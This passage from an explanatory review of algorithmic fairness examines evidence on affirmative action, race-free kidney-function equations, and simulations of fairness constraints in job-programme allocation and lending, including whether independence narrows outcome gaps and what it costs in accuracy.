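Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, found that court-imposed affirmative action plans raised Black employment in law enforcement by between 4.5 and 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends. The working-paper version (Miller and Segal, 2008) followed 479 large state and local law enforcement agencies from 1973 to 2005. Courts imposed plans on 117 of them, and 67 of those plans ended during the period. The working paper reports a gain of 4.5 points in the lower ranks and 6.2 points in the higher ones.

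In the fifteen years after a force's plan ended, Black employment there did not fall relative to forces that had never been sued, but it grew much more slowly than in forces whose plans continued. Black employment had followed the same trend in forces whose plans ended and those whose plans continued until then, so the end of the plans probably caused the slowdown.

Long police careers are unlikely to fully explain why forces kept their gains after the plans ended. Officers hired under a plan often stay for decades, but if a force replaced 5% of its officers a year and immediately returned to its old pattern of hiring, it would lose more than half of the gain in fifteen years. Some change in recruitment must therefore have outlived most of the plans. But progress slowed, so the forces had not reached a point where it would continue at the same speed by itself.

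### Universities after bans on affirmative action

Several US states have banned affirmative action at their public universities since the 1990s, providing evidence of what happens when preferences end. Long and Bateman (2020), in *Long-Run Changes in Underrepresentation After Affirmative Action Bans in Public Universities*, measured how far the share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students fell short of those groups' share of the state's high school graduates. The averages below come from the American Educational Research Association's press release, *Study* (2020).

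| Universities | Shortfall in the year before the ban | Shortfall in the year after | Shortfall by 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 studied | 15.7 points | 16.8 points | 17.9 points |
| 9 state flagships | 11.2 points | 13.9 points | 14.3 points |
| 10 "elite" universities | 18.7 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |

The shortfall was already large before the bans on affirmative action, grew immediately after them, and had not returned to its earlier level up to twenty years later. The universities had tried to compensate with measures such as guaranteeing places to the best students at every high school and giving poor families more financial aid.

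The later growth in the shortfall is harder to interpret than the jump when the bans began. The minority share of students rose after universities adopted these alternatives, but the minority share of high school graduates rose faster. If minorities went from 30% to 45% of a state's graduates and from 15% to 25% of a university's students, the shortfall would grow from 15 points to 20, even though the minority share of students would have risen from half the minority share of graduates to slightly more than half. Long and Bateman's figures also compare each university with its own past, without a control group of universities in states that had no ban.

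Police forces and contractors kept their gains when the rules ended, but universities' gains shrank almost immediately. Turnover may explain some of the difference. A university admits a new class every year and the old one soon leaves, so a change in admissions has a visible effect quickly. Also, a contractor that lost its contract could keep recruiting as before, but a ban made the universities' existing methods illegal.

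Decades of affirmative action had clearly not made groups equally well prepared for these universities. If they had, removing it would have made little difference. There was little reason to expect equal preparation, because a few selective universities can hardly transform the schools and family incomes of a whole state. According to Long, the gap in median household income between Black and white Americans would take more than a thousand years to close at the pace of the previous twenty years.

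### Enrolment since 2023 and the end of the contractor rule

In June 2023, the US Supreme Court effectively banned the use of race in admissions at public and private colleges. *College Enrollment Patterns After SFFA v. Harvard* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) linked the test records of more than 12 million students to the colleges they attended, and compared colleges that had to change their admissions with those that didn't, mainly public colleges in states with earlier bans. In the first year, the share of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students at highly selective colleges fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, or about 18%.

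Students from the affected groups who had good scores mostly went to less selective colleges instead. Among those who scored 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT, the US college entrance test, the chance of enrolling at one of twelve top private universities fell from 25.6% to 18.8%, while the chance of enrolling at a fairly selective public college rose by 4.4 percentage points. Other students' chances hardly changed at any score, because the affected groups are a small minority among high scorers. Bloem and colleagues can't be certain that the ruling caused all of these changes, because a new federal financial aid form caused long delays that year. But those delays should have hurt poorer students of every race.

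Black students' share of enrollment at elite colleges has not generally recovered in later figures. Bloomberg's *College Diversity Drops Again as Trump Ramps Up Scrutiny* (2026) reported that 25 of 27 elite colleges had a smaller share of Black first-year students in autumn 2025 than in 2023. *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year, Asian Enrollment Rises* (Muir, 2026) reported shares of 18%, 14%, 11.5% and 9.3% for the Harvard classes that entered from 2023 to 2026. Harvard has changed how it calculates these shares, so the first figure is not fully comparable with the rest. Yale's share fell from 12% to 10% in 2026, while Princeton's rose from 5% to 8.4%, so a single college's share can change a lot in a year, in either direction.

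The contractor rule ended on 21 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246. Miller's finding that gains made under the rule persist may not hold for this change. The firms he studied left the rule one at a time, while it still applied to many of their competitors, and nothing discouraged them from continuing their efforts. The 2025 order freed every contractor at once and also required them to certify that they run no illegal diversity programmes, which gives cautious firms a reason to drop even lawful ones. *Job pipelines for Black and Latino students 'dry up'* (Kastenbaum, 2026) links a decline in routes into work to attacks on diversity programmes and affirmative action in general. Separating the effect of the revoked rule from that of a weak job market will take several years of workforce records.

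### How close these rules came to independence

None of the studies of contractors, police forces or enrolment measured the outcome gap. A group's higher share of jobs or university places shows only whom employers hired and universities admitted.

Using a survey of more than 3,200 employers in four US cities, Holzer and Neumark found some evidence that Black and Hispanic workers hired under affirmative action had lower educational qualifications, but little evidence that most groups of these workers performed substantially worse on the job. This suggests that some of them were more capable than their qualifications indicated. The finding covers only people who were hired, though, and doesn't show whether the groups' abilities moved closer together over time.

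The rules also differed from independence, because contractors had to compare their workforce with the *qualified* people in the area, whereas independence requires equal selection rates among all applicants. Suppose 15% of qualified local workers are Black, and a firm has 20 vacancies and 200 applicants, 60 of them Black. If it hires three Black applicants, it meets the 15% goal, but it has hired 5% of Black applicants and 12% of the others. Independence would require it to hire six Black applicants. Contractors in the 1970s rarely met even the goals they set for themselves.

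Universities did not select at equal rates under affirmative action either. According to Higher Ed Today's *New Data Highlights Demographic Shifts in College Admissions Prior to Enrollment* (2025), Black students made up 8.3% of applicants to selective institutions in 2023 but 6.6% of those admitted. Their admission rate was therefore about 78% of everyone else's. In 2024 they made up 8.7% of applicants and 5.9% of those admitted, and the ratio fell to about 66%. The ruling moved these colleges further from equal rates, but they had never had them. (These are totals for many colleges, and the ratio at a single college could be quite different.)

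People can also respond to a hiring goal in ways that a predictor can't. If Miller is right, contractors looked for applicants in new places and found better ways to judge them. When a lender adds an independence constraint to its software, the software usually applies new cut-offs to the same data. The constraint might give the lender a reason to collect better information about the disadvantaged group, as the rule seems to have done for employers, but the lender would still have to decide to collect it.

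### Race in estimates of kidney function

US medical institutions changed a predictor used on millions of people for the sake of fairness. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A standard equation from 2009 multiplied the result by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. A higher number means healthier kidneys, so the equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same age, sex and creatinine level.

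This mattered for transplants because US patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time only when their estimate is 20 or below. A white patient with an unadjusted result of 18 would qualify. For a Black patient with the same result, the equation raised the estimate to 20.9, and waiting time could not start until the unadjusted result had dropped to about 17.2.

In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without race. The national transplant network banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients on their lists who had lost waiting time and restore it. By March 2024, the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the list, had counted more than 14,000 Black patients with corrected times. They gained two years on average, and more than 2,800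 of them had received a transplant. Some would have received one anyway, so the number of extra transplants is smaller. Because there are far fewer kidneys than patients, moving one person up the list makes someone else wait longer.

The change had large effects on people's lives, but it doesn't test independence, because the network removed race from the inputs without requiring the same share of each group to qualify. Kidney failure is several times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, so such a requirement would have the same problem as Hertweck and colleagues' prenatal therapy example.

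Correcting the equation changed patients' records without immediately changing their kidney function. The new records then changed who received treatment. Any effect on the actual difference in health between the groups would have to come later, from patients getting transplants sooner than they otherwise would have.

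## Job programmes and simulated loans: equalising predictions compared with equalising outcomes

Selecting both groups at equal rates is an indirect way to narrow an outcome gap. An institution could instead forecast how each policy would affect people's lives and choose one that brings the groups' outcomes closer. Two simulations, one of employment offices and one of a lender, compare these approaches. In both, targeting outcomes narrows the gap more but requires far more knowledge of how people respond.

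### Predicting who will stay unemployed

Several countries use software to predict which newly unemployed people are likely to be out of work for a long time. In Flanders, Belgium, caseworkers contact the people at highest risk first. Austria planned to focus help on people with middling prospects, reasoning that the rest would either find work anyway or hardly benefit.

Zezulka and Genin (2024) simulated both policies in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, using the records of 32,148 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Caseworkers had decided which of them would join one of six programmes, such as language courses or vocational training, and 41.4% then stayed out of work for at least another year. The rate was 43.6% for women and 39.7% for men, an outcome gap of 3.9 percentage points.

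The simulated office ranks people by predicted risk and gives out programme places in that order. Zezulka and Genin compared three predictors. The first had no constraint. The second had to come close to independence, meaning it predicted long-term unemployment about equally often for women and men. The third had to come close to equality of opportunity, meaning it correctly identified about the same share of the women and of the men who would stay unemployed.

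### Estimating what other assignments would have done

The records show how each person fared in the programme they attended, but not how they would have fared in another. Zezulka and Genin fill this in with a method called doubly robust estimation. One model predicts a person's risk in a given programme, and another predicts the chance that a caseworker would have sent them there. For people who did attend, the method corrects the predicted risk:

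corrected risk = predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance of attending,

where the actual outcome is 1 for someone who stayed unemployed and 0 for someone who didn't.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 similar people took a computer course, and the first model predicts that all 1,000 would have a 40% risk of staying unemployed if they took it. Only 6 of the 20 stayed unemployed, or 30%. The 980 people who didn't attend keep the predicted 40%, but the corrections for the 20 who did are large enough to bring the average over all 1,000 down to 30%. The method is called doubly robust because the average is right if either of the two models is right.

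A group's unemployment rate under a new policy is then an average of these estimated risks, weighted by how often the policy would send each type of person to each programme. Zezulka and Genin prove that this works under certain assumptions, of which four could plausibly fail:

- The records contain everything that affected both the caseworker's choice and the person's chance of finding work. This is the strongest assumption, although the Swiss records do include caseworkers' own assessments of their clients.
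- The new policy sends people only to programmes that similar people attended before.
- A programme helps a given person as much as it did before, even when many more people attend. This would fail if trained people simply took jobs that others would have got.
- The same kinds of people become unemployed as before.

The last assumption excludes the feedback loop, so the study can show whether a policy would narrow the gap among one year's unemployed, but not whether a narrower gap would carry over to later years.

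### What equalised predictions did to the gap

The table gives the estimated rates of long-term unemployment when the office starts with the people at highest risk, as in Flanders, and gives each person the most effective programme that still has room. (Zezulka and Genin calculated the gaps before rounding.)

| Programme places | Predictor | Everyone | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
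| As in 2003 | Caseworkers' actual choices | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| As in 2003 | Unconstrained | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| As in 2003 | Near independence | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points |
| As in 2003 | Near equality of opportunity | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times as many | Unconstrained | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Five times as many | Near independence | 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 points |
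| Five times as many | Near equality of opportunity | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Zezulka and Genin conclude that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce both total unemployment and the gender gap. Their figures support only the claim about the gender gap, since total unemployment hardly changes. With five times as many places, the predictor that nearly satisfies independence leaves roughly 130 more women and 160 fewer men in long-term unemployment than the unconstrained one.

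The constraints did not reduce accuracy, which was between 64% and 65% for all three predictors, but they were met only approximately. The unconstrained predictor flagged a larger share of women than men as likely to stay unemployed, with a difference of 11.6 percentage points, and the independence constraint reduced this difference to 4.1 points. Full independence might have left a larger outcome gap.

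The 0.7-point difference at the 2003 number of places is small, and Zezulka and Genin give no margins of error for these rates. But the unconstrained predictor left the smallest gap in every version they tested, including the Austrian policy and versions that assigned programmes at random. These versions all use the same people and the same estimated effects, so they aren't separate confirmations.

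### When a positive prediction means need

A positive prediction marks merit in lending but need in the employment office. The bank expects group B to repay less often, so it gives them fewer loans, and equalising selection rates moves loans towards group B. The employment office gives women more of the places because they are at higher risk, and equalising the predictions takes some of those places away.

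Suppose that 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men would stay unemployed without training, that the office knows exactly who they are, and that training gets 40% of them into work.

| Training places | Rule | Places for women and men | Women and men still unemployed | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | In proportion to need | 30, 20 | 48, 32 | 16 points | 80 |
| 50 | Equal rates | 25, 25 | 50, 30 | 20 points | 80 |
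| 100 | In proportion to need | 60, 40 | 36, 24 | 12 points | 60 |
| 100 | Equal rates | 50, 50 | 40, 24 | 16 points | 64 |

With 50 places, equal rates leave the total unchanged and widen the gap, as in the Swiss simulation. With 100 places, they also raise the total, because ten men who would have found work anyway take places from ten women who needed them. The Swiss total may have stayed the same even with many more places because the predictions were wrong for more than a third of people, so changing the ranking did little to direct places to those who would benefit most.

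The feedback argument works only if equal selection rates give the disadvantaged group more opportunity. They do not when the group already gets more of the benefit because it needs more. Whether independence helps a group therefore depends on what the institution does with a positive prediction. If an office refused to help people at high risk, a high score would be a disadvantage, and equalising scores could help women.

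The Austrian policy comes close to this, because it puts the people at highest risk at the back of the queue along with those at lowest risk. But under that policy, the predictor near independence left a gap of 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the unconstrained predictor. This is probably because the simulated policy still ranks its middle group from higher to lower risk, so the best places go to people whose risk is well above average. The Austrian policy was also no more efficient than the Flemish one, as both had the same total.

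Equal numbers of places may also not help two groups equally if one group mostly gets the less effective programmes. Computer courses and vocational training each cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points on average, but they had only 869 places between them. Job search programmes had 5,868 places and raised the risk by 3.4 points. Assigning each person the best available programme instead of a random one cut total unemployment by about 1.5 points with the number of places available in 2003 and 3.7 points with five times as many, a much larger effect than any choice of predictor had.

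### A lender that learns while borrowers grow richer

Zezulka and Genin hold the population fixed, whereas in Palit and colleagues' lending simulator, loans change both how wealthy people are and how often they apply. The simulator follows 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on US income data. Men start out $13,200 richer on average. A repaid loan adds 17% of its value to the borrower's wealth. Richer groups apply more often, and each approval temporarily increases applications from the same group.

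Wealth in this simulator never shrinks, so old advantages do not decay as they do in Paaßen and colleagues' model. Each person's chance of repaying is also fixed, and the average is 85% in both groups, so the outcome gap in repayment is zero throughout. The simulation can therefore test whether equal selection rates would keep the groups' wealth from diverging, but not whether they would close a gap in repayment.

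The lender learns by trial and error, adjusting its approval rule after every 200 rounds of applications. Its reward combines profit with a fairness penalty, which applies to departures from equality of opportunity in one version and to a wealth gap between men and women in another. The weight on the penalty rises while the departure or gap is above a set limit and falls once it is below. The table shows the results after 3,000 adjustments, averaged over ten runs, for a lender that accounts for how its loans will change the population.

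| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 |
| Profit and equality of opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 |
| Profit and a small wealth gap, with self-adjusting weight | 1.30 | 72 |
| Profit and a small wealth gap, with fixed weight | 4.91 | 47 |

### Why equality of opportunity stopped constraining the lender

The lender almost immediately brought the approval rates of creditworthy men and women within the permitted 10 points of each other. The weight on the penalty fell to its minimum within the first 40 adjustments, after which the lender was in effect maximising profit.

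This lender also had nearly equal selection rates, approving about 65% of applications from each group. But men ended up filing 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, so the average man received 318 loans and the average woman 80. A fixed rule of approving everyone, which satisfies independence perfectly, produced an even larger wealth gap of 3,263. Even with equal approval rates, the richer group gained more because it applied more often and each repaid loan led to further applications from that group.

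Under the three versions of equality of opportunity that Palit and colleagues tested, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. The lender had no reason to approve people it didn't count as creditworthy, and their position never improved enough for them to qualify.

### What the constraint on wealth achieved

A penalty on the wealth gap rewards the lender for loans to whichever group is poorer and penalises it for loans to the other group. The penalty continues to affect lending because the richer group keeps applying for more loans and the gap keeps reopening. With a fixed weight on this penalty, the lender earned two thirds of what the profit-only lender did, and only 1% of each group never received a loan.

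In absolute terms the gap grew from 13 to 47, but by then the average woman had gained about 740 and the average man about 770, so the groups were much closer in relative terms than at the start. A lender that refused everyone would have left the gap at 13, so a small gap can't be the whole aim. The profit motive keeps this lender from levelling down in this way.

The result is also less secure than the table suggests, for several reasons.

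The lender's profit depends on the weight. When the weight adjusted itself, as it had for equality of opportunity, the lender earned only about a sixth of what it earned when pursuing profit alone. Palit and colleagues then chose a fixed weight after seeing how the self-adjusting weights behaved in training. A real lender would have to find its own weight, probably while lending to real people.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel when averaged over runs. If men end 200 ahead in one run and women 200 ahead in another, the average difference is zero. For the lender with the self-adjusting weight, the average difference was 72, but the typical gap in a single run was 252. That typical gap grew to about 1,200 when Palit and colleagues doubled the strength of the population's response to lending, and the gap varied widely from run to run.

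They also argue that the lender has to anticipate how borrowers will respond. Their preferred learner predicts this by running a simplified copy of the simulator, which gives it the equations that govern wealth and applications. An ordinary version that treats the population as fixed did much worse, with a gap of 745 and a profit of 0.37 million. But soft actor-critic, another learner that doesn't anticipate the response, ended with an average gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million under the same penalty. Palit and colleagues set it aside as a baseline because it used much the same credit cut-off whatever objective it was given. Its result still suggests that penalising the wealth gap mattered more than predicting how people would react.

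The form of the penalty mattered greatly. When the lender aimed to raise the poorer group's wealth, with no penalty for the gap itself, women overtook men and finished 3,082 ahead.

The lender with the fixed weight approved men and women at similar rates on average (59% and 58% of applications), but often not in individual runs. The difference between the two rates had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across runs, compared with about 1 point under equality of opportunity. This lender could favour the group that had fallen behind, which a strict independence rule would have forbidden because it requires equal selection rates.

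### Choosing where the groups should end up

A penalty corrects the gap as it appears. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) instead choose the long-run state they want and then search for one fixed policy that leads to it.

Suppose everyone has either a low or a high credit score, and each year 20% of people with high scores fall to low ones. A person's chance of moving up depends on their group and the decision made about them.

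| Low-score applicant | Moves up if refused | Moves up if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 40% |
| Group B | 10% | 30% |

If the bank approves no low-score applicants in A, 20% of them move up each year. That balances the 20% of high scorers who fall back, so half of A ends up with high scores. If the bank approves half of the low-score applicants in B, 20% of them also move up on average, so half of B ends up with high scores too. Both groups reach this state wherever they start. The bank equalises outcomes by using a different approval rate for each group, and different treatment was often necessary in Zhang and colleagues' model as well.

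Rateike and colleagues use a general theorem about such systems, called Markov chains. If people can eventually get from any score to any other, the scores don't move in a fixed cycle, and the chances of moving stay constant, each group settles into a single long-run distribution of scores. A computer can then search for a policy whose long-run distribution meets the chosen goal. If none exists, the institution can't reach that goal with a fixed policy under the same assumptions and has to change something else.

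Under the theorem, a temporary measure, such as a one-off subsidy that raises group B's scores, changes how the group reaches the long-run state but not the state itself. A lasting change to what happens after a decision can change that state. In one simulation with FICO scores, a programme that advised refused applicants on how to qualify raised the long-run share of good borrowers who got loans from about 81% to 94%.

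In their main experiments, Rateike and colleagues aimed for the highest profit compatible with long-run equality of opportunity, not for equal repayment rates. A comparison bank that retrained its model to satisfy that criterion at every step ended up lending to everyone. The fixed policy met the criterion and made only slightly less profit than an unconstrained bank. The test conditions were ideal because the designers knew exactly how scores would respond to decisions.

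### When the assumed responses are wrong

If the bank in the example overestimates how much loans help group B, its fixed policy does not close the gap. Suppose approval gives low-score applicants in B a 20% chance of moving up, not the 30% the bank expects. With half of them approved, 15% move up each year and only 43% of B ends up with high scores. A gap of 7 points remains for as long as the bank keeps the policy.

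Rateike and colleagues measured this kind of error in a simulation based on COMPAS, the records of US defendants that Zhang and colleagues also used. The goal was again equality of opportunity, to within 1 percentage point.

| Source of knowledge about responses | Difference in the long run | Average difference over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Estimated from past records | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
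| Learned from scratch while making decisions | 8.0 points | 7.7 points |
| Estimated from past records, then updated while making decisions | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |

The policy missed the target by a wide margin when the responses were estimated from about 5,300 past cases. But its long-run payoff was almost the same as with exact knowledge of the responses (0.0486 compared with 0.0489), so an institution that watched only its profits would not have noticed the mistake. Ten rounds of updating nearly removed the error. However, the COMPAS records take two years to show whether someone reoffended. If each round took that long, ten would take twenty years, and the responses might change in the meantime.

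Independence requires no knowledge of how people respond, but it gives a bank no control over where the groups end up.

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* aims for equal average *gains* in qualification, and breaks any difference in gains into three parts. The first is the immediate effect of decisions on people's qualifications. The second is the delayed effect, since today's decision changes a person's situation when the next one is made. The third is the difference that would have arisen if the institution had refused everyone. Suppose group A's average credit score would rise by 12 points over several years of lending, and group B's by 7. If the bank lent to nobody, they would rise by 5 and 3. Then 2 of the 5 points of difference do not come from the bank's decisions.

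Separating these parts requires knowing how scores change in both groups after a refusal as well as after a loan. In the paper's experiments, the lender learned by repeated trials in a simulator, where they harm nobody. It left smaller differences in gains between the groups than three other learning methods did, as expected, since those methods had other aims. An extended version also counted the groups' starting differences, so that equal total gains would mean equal qualifications at the end. It brought the two groups' distributions closer together than the other methods did, but it assumes that nothing else influences both group membership and starting qualifications. The experiments didn't test what happens when the simulator misrepresents real borrowers.

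The result also depends on how the designer measures a gain. The paper's simulations use the cube of the credit score, on the grounds that progress is harder near the top. A step from 2 to 3 then counts as 19, and a step from 6 to 7 counts as 127. To match one group's step near the top, the other group has to take nearly seven steps near the bottom. With the uncubed score, one step would be enough.

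## Whether the accuracy cost of independence disappears after deployment

The last step of the feedback argument is that equal selection rates no longer reduce accuracy once they have closed the outcome gap. This is true of a perfect predictor, but a real predictor's accuracy also depends on how much the bank knows about each group.

### When the cost reaches zero

Suppose the bank predicts perfectly, the gap starts at 20 points, and equal selection rates halve it every round. The smallest possible sum of the two groups' error rates then falls from 20 points to 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Over all rounds it totals 40 points, the same as two rounds at the original gap. If the gap shrank by only a tenth each round, the total would be 200 points.

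The bank never gets those 40 points back in accuracy. An unconstrained perfect predictor makes no errors in any round, so convergence can only bring the constrained one level with it. (The bank may still recover its money, as the college did in one version of Mouzannar and colleagues' model.)

Equal base rates are not enough when the predictor is imperfect. Suppose half of each group would repay. A lender can tell from group A's features exactly who would repay, but group B's features are useless, so everyone in B has an estimated 50% chance of repaying. If the lender requires a 60% chance, it accepts half of A and nobody in B. This threshold means that a default costs 1.5 times what a repaid loan earns. The results for 100 applicants in each group are as follows.

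| Policy | Loans to A | Loans to B | Repaid | Defaulted | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Equal selection rates | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 37.5 |

Equal selection rates cost this lender a quarter of its profit. The number of wrong decisions stays at 50, but only because the base rate is 50%, which makes lending to half of group B at random as accurate as refusing everyone. If 40 in each group would repay, equal rates would raise the errors in group B from 40 to 48.

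This cost won't disappear with time, since there is no gap left to close, but better information about B would remove it. Equal selection rates might help the lender get that information, because it now sees whether 50 people in B repay or default, but only if it also collects features that predict who will repay.

In general, enforcing independence does not reduce accuracy when the same share of each group has an estimated chance of repaying above the lender's cut-off. This can happen by coincidence even when the gap between base rates is large. Suppose half of A has a 90% chance and half a 30% chance, while half of B has a 70% chance and half a 10% chance. The base rates are 60% and 40%, yet a lender with a cut-off of 60% accepts half of each group. A lender with a cut-off of 80% would accept half of A and nobody in B. Independence leaves accuracy unchanged at every cut-off only if the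 estimates have the same distribution in both groups. If the estimates are correct on average, this requires equal base rates and equally informative features.

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites a result by Menon and Williamson that maximum accuracy and fairness are compatible only if group and outcome are independent. When fairness means independence, this is true if maximum accuracy means making no mistakes. It can be false if maximum accuracy means the best the available information allows, because the lucky lender above has such a rule and satisfies independence despite a 20-point gap in outcomes between the groups.

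### Features that reveal less about one group

The unequal-information example is extreme, but *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) argues that a milder version explains much of the conflict in practice. The paper assumes that the labels are correct and that half of each group is qualified. The groups differ only in how well the features separate qualified from unqualified people, perhaps because one group has had fewer opportunities to show what it can do.

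In their example, qualified people average 4 on an exam in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in group A and 1 in group B, all with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for A and 2.5 for B, with error rates of 2.3% and 6.7%. Each group then has a selection rate of 50%, so enforcing independence does not reduce accuracy. Enforcing equality of opportunity does, because the institution must lower B's cut-off to 2 to accept the same share of qualified people in B as in A, which raises B's error rate to 9.1%.

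Independence also leads to worse decisions when some mistakes are more harmful than others. If the institution wanted at least an 80% chance that each person was qualified, it would select 48% of A and 44% of B.

Dutta and colleagues prove that collecting another feature better separates the groups' qualified members from their unqualified ones if and only if it adds information about the outcome beyond what the existing features provide. In their example, adding a second, weaker exam for group B lowers that group's best error rate to 5.7%, and the extra errors from enforcing equality of opportunity fall from 2.4 percentage points to 1.6. The trade-off shrinks because the institution has more information, without anyone becoming more qualified.

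### Judging a policy on the population it creates

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a trade-off measured before deployment still exists afterwards. In their setup, a bank has a set of policies that give different weights to fairness. On the existing data, none of these policies can be made fairer without costing the bank more. After the bank deploys a policy, its decisions change people's credit scores, and the same people apply again under the same cut-offs. Valdrighi and colleagues then compare the policies, each on the population that results from it.

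A fairer policy is better for both sides if, after deployment, it is at least as good as the bank's preferred policy on both the bank's losses and fairness, and strictly better on one of them. It can overcome a higher initial loss if it improves the population enough. Suppose the bank's loss before deployment is 10 under its preferred policy and 13 under the fairer one. If the losses afterwards are 10 and 9, the change in the population has reduced the fairer policy's loss by 4, more than its initial disadvantage of 3. The fairer policy is then better for both sides, provided it is still at least as fair as the other.

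The gain comes from applicants near the bank's break-even point. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, so the bank breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of repaying. The first loan to that person earns nothing on average. If they repay, their chance of repaying the next loan rises to, say, 90%, and that loan earns an average of 0.5 times the profit on a repaid loan. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Making the first loan therefore adds an average of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan in the next round, whereas refusing it adds nothing.

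For a bank that counts only the profits and losses on its loans, the condition is that repayment makes people more likely to repay again. The bank should then lend to slightly riskier people than today's data would justify. Valdrighi and colleagues count only the second round's losses. Adding the first round would not change the conclusion if the bank lowered its threshold slightly, because it loses almost nothing on people just below its break-even point, but it could if the bank lowered its threshold a lot.

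### Helping the worst-off group or equalising the groups

Whether fairness stops reducing accuracy after deployment also depends on how the bank defines fairness. Suppose it refuses 30% of applicants in group A and 60% in group B. A "Rawlsian" aim, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is to lower the higher rate. An egalitarian aim is to shrink the 30-point difference, and reaching zero satisfies independence. Raising group A's refusal rate to 40% would be a 10-point improvement on the egalitarian measure but no improvement on the Rawlsian one.

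Under the Rawlsian aim, the bank's gain from marginal applicants in B is enough to make a small weight on fairness better than none. The egalitarian aim can also mean refusing good applicants in A, so the gain on B has to exceed the loss on A. B must also not end up with the lower refusal rate, since that could open a gap in the other direction.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested both aims on the FICO data, with 12% Black and 88% white applicants. A default cost the bank five times what a repaid loan earned. Repaying a loan raised an applicant's score by 75 points, defaulting lowered it by 150, and being refused lowered it by 50. Under both aims, the bank lowered the cut-off for Black applicants. Under the Rawlsian aim, it left the cut-off for white applicants at about 600, but under the egalitarian aim, it raised that cut-off to 700 when the weight on fairness was close to 0.4.

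The Rawlsian bank's losses after deployment fell as the weight on fairness rose from zero to about 0.2. The egalitarian bank did best with no weight on fairness, because adding weight lost it more on white applicants, the large majority, than it gained on Black applicants. Pursuing the egalitarian aim, which corresponds to independence, therefore still left the bank worse off after deployment.

The next table shows how the Rawlsian result changes with the reward for repaying. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

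| Points gained by repaying | Weights that a higher weight beats on both counts | Cut-off for Black applicants at the end of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below about 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below about 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below about 0.27 | about 550 |

The case for fairness is stronger when repaying raises a borrower's score more. But the changes in score are assumptions, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, and the result also depends on the penalty for refusal. If a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with at least a 44% chance of repaying, compared with two-thirds in Liu and colleagues' model. In this experiment, fairness for applicants is also defined as fewer refusals, so a loan counts as a benefit even to someone who defaults on it.

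Valdrighi and colleagues study only one round of changes. They do not test whether the advantage of a fairer policy would grow or fade if the bank kept lending, so their results do not show that the trade-off eventually disappears.

### When accuracy improves because people are worse off

A bank that measures accuracy instead of profit also counts refusing someone who would have repaid as a mistake. It can reduce these mistakes by making people less likely to repay.

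Suppose 100 people in group B each have a 45% chance of repaying a loan, and the bank's unconstrained policy refuses anyone below 50%. It refuses all of them and is wrong about the 45 who would have repaid. A fairer policy lends to them all, and 55 default. Suppose a default cuts a person's chance of repaying the next loan to 10%, while repaying leaves it at 45%. In the next round, the bank refuses the defaulters, mostly correctly, and lends again to the other 45 people. It is now wrong about 30 people, compared with 45 under the unconstrained policy, but the group's average chance of repaying has fallen from 45% to 26%.

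Valdrighi and colleagues used FICO data and assumed that scores could never rise and would fall by 150 points after a default. As the weight on fairness increased from zero, the bank's later accuracy improved while Black applicants became less likely to repay. The same policies did not improve the bank's profit. The accuracy cost of independence can also vanish when both groups end up at a lower level, so a lender that reports convergence should report base rates alongside accuracy.

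### Using a policy's influence to satisfy conflicting criteria

On fixed data, independence conflicts with accuracy and with two other fairness criteria, equalised odds and sufficiency. Equalised odds requires equal error rates in both groups. Sufficiency requires that accepted people succeed at the same rate in both groups, and that refused people would also have succeeded at the same rate in both groups if accepted. Apart from trivial rules such as a lottery, no rule can satisfy two of the three fairness criteria unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome gap is zero.

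Researchers have usually treated these exceptions as curiosities. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, make the zero gap a goal, because an employer's hiring policy affects which skills people acquire. They look for a policy under which the groups become equally productive in the long run and all three criteria hold for the resulting population.

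In their simplest labour market, each worker has one skill and the employer sets a cut-off on one interview score. If training is more expensive for group B, the employer has to give B a stronger incentive to train in order to equalise skills. That means using a different cut-off for B, which produces different error rates. The employer can therefore equalise skills or error rates, but not both.

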